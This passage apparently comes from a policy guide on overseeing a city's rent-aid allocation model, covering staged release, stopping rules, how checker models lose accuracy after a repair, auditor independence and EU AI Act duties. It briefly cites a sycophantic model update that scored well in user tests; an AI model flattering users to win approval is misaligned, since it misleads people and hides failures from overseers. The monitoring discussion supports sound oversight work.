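The first stage is therefore useful mainly for catching large shifts. A 17-point gap would cause about 14 extra refusals a month in B at that stage, compared with about 136 after a full release. To find smaller shifts, the city can run both versions on the full list of applications and review the cases where they disagree.

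The operator should write the stopping rules before the release. For instance, it could pause the release if the new version moves more than 24 grants a month from B to A compared with the reference version, and roll it back if a statistical alarm shows a breach. A named official should have the power to stop the release immediately. High approval shouldn't count as a reason to continue, since OpenAI's sycophantic update also did well in user tests.

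A successful repair can make later problems harder to detect. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied models that check one property of a system's output, in cases where the operator grades the checker by how well it predicts overall success. Suppose a rent-aid decision succeeds only if it is fair and the payment arrives on time, and that the city has a perfect fairness checker. The checker always ranks a success above an unfair decision, but it can only guess between a success and a fair decision with a late payment. If a share $q$ of the failures are of the second kind, it ranks the pair correctly with probability

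$$1 - \frac{q}{2}.$$

Suppose a checker detects unfair decisions perfectly but does no better than chance on late payments. If 20% of failures are late payments, it scores 90%. After a repair removes most of the unfair decisions, late payments might make up 96% of the remaining failures, and the same checker would score 52%.

If the city concludes that the checker is broken and retrains it on recent decisions, it can make the checker worse, because hardly any of those decisions are unfair. When Cieślak and Łubiński retrained a text checker with only eight examples of the failure it was meant to catch, it scored 54.5%, barely better than guessing. In another experiment, retraining checkers on overall success made them worse at recognising the original failure and led to more violations later on. Keeping known failures in the training data prevented this. The city should therefore keep a collection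 of unfair allocations from before the repair and test its checkers on them directly.

The outside auditor who draws the sample of refusals should also check how the city trains the system, chooses between versions and edits its rules, because public approval can still influence one of these after the city has removed it from another. The audit isn't independent if the housing department can dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome result.

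### Duties under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, some of this monitoring will become compulsory. The AI Act generally treats a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The duties for such systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

If a high-risk system keeps learning after launch, Article 15 requires its provider to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to address any feedback loop that remains. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it into use under its own name. The article could apply if refusals discourage B households from answering the survey and the system then learns from the answers. But it doesn't mention approval rewards, and it's unclear whether it covers a system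 that changes only when staff retrain it or choose a new version.

Other articles cover monitoring and changes:

- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan.
- Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to monitor it. If that organisation has reason to believe that the system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.
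- Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a large gap between ethnic groups might qualify.
- Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using a high-risk system, and to update the assessment when the facts change.
- Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Changes to a learning system don't count if the provider planned and documented them in the original assessment.

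A city that builds its own system has the duties of both provider and user. Under Article 43, it has a practical reason to describe its planned updates and their limits in advance, because an unplanned new fairness objective might require a fresh assessment.

None of these articles sets a maximum gap in missed-need rates or explicitly requires a random audit of refusals. The Act also isn't meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people. A points table that staff edit by hand could therefore fall outside these duties, even if staff edit it to raise approval.
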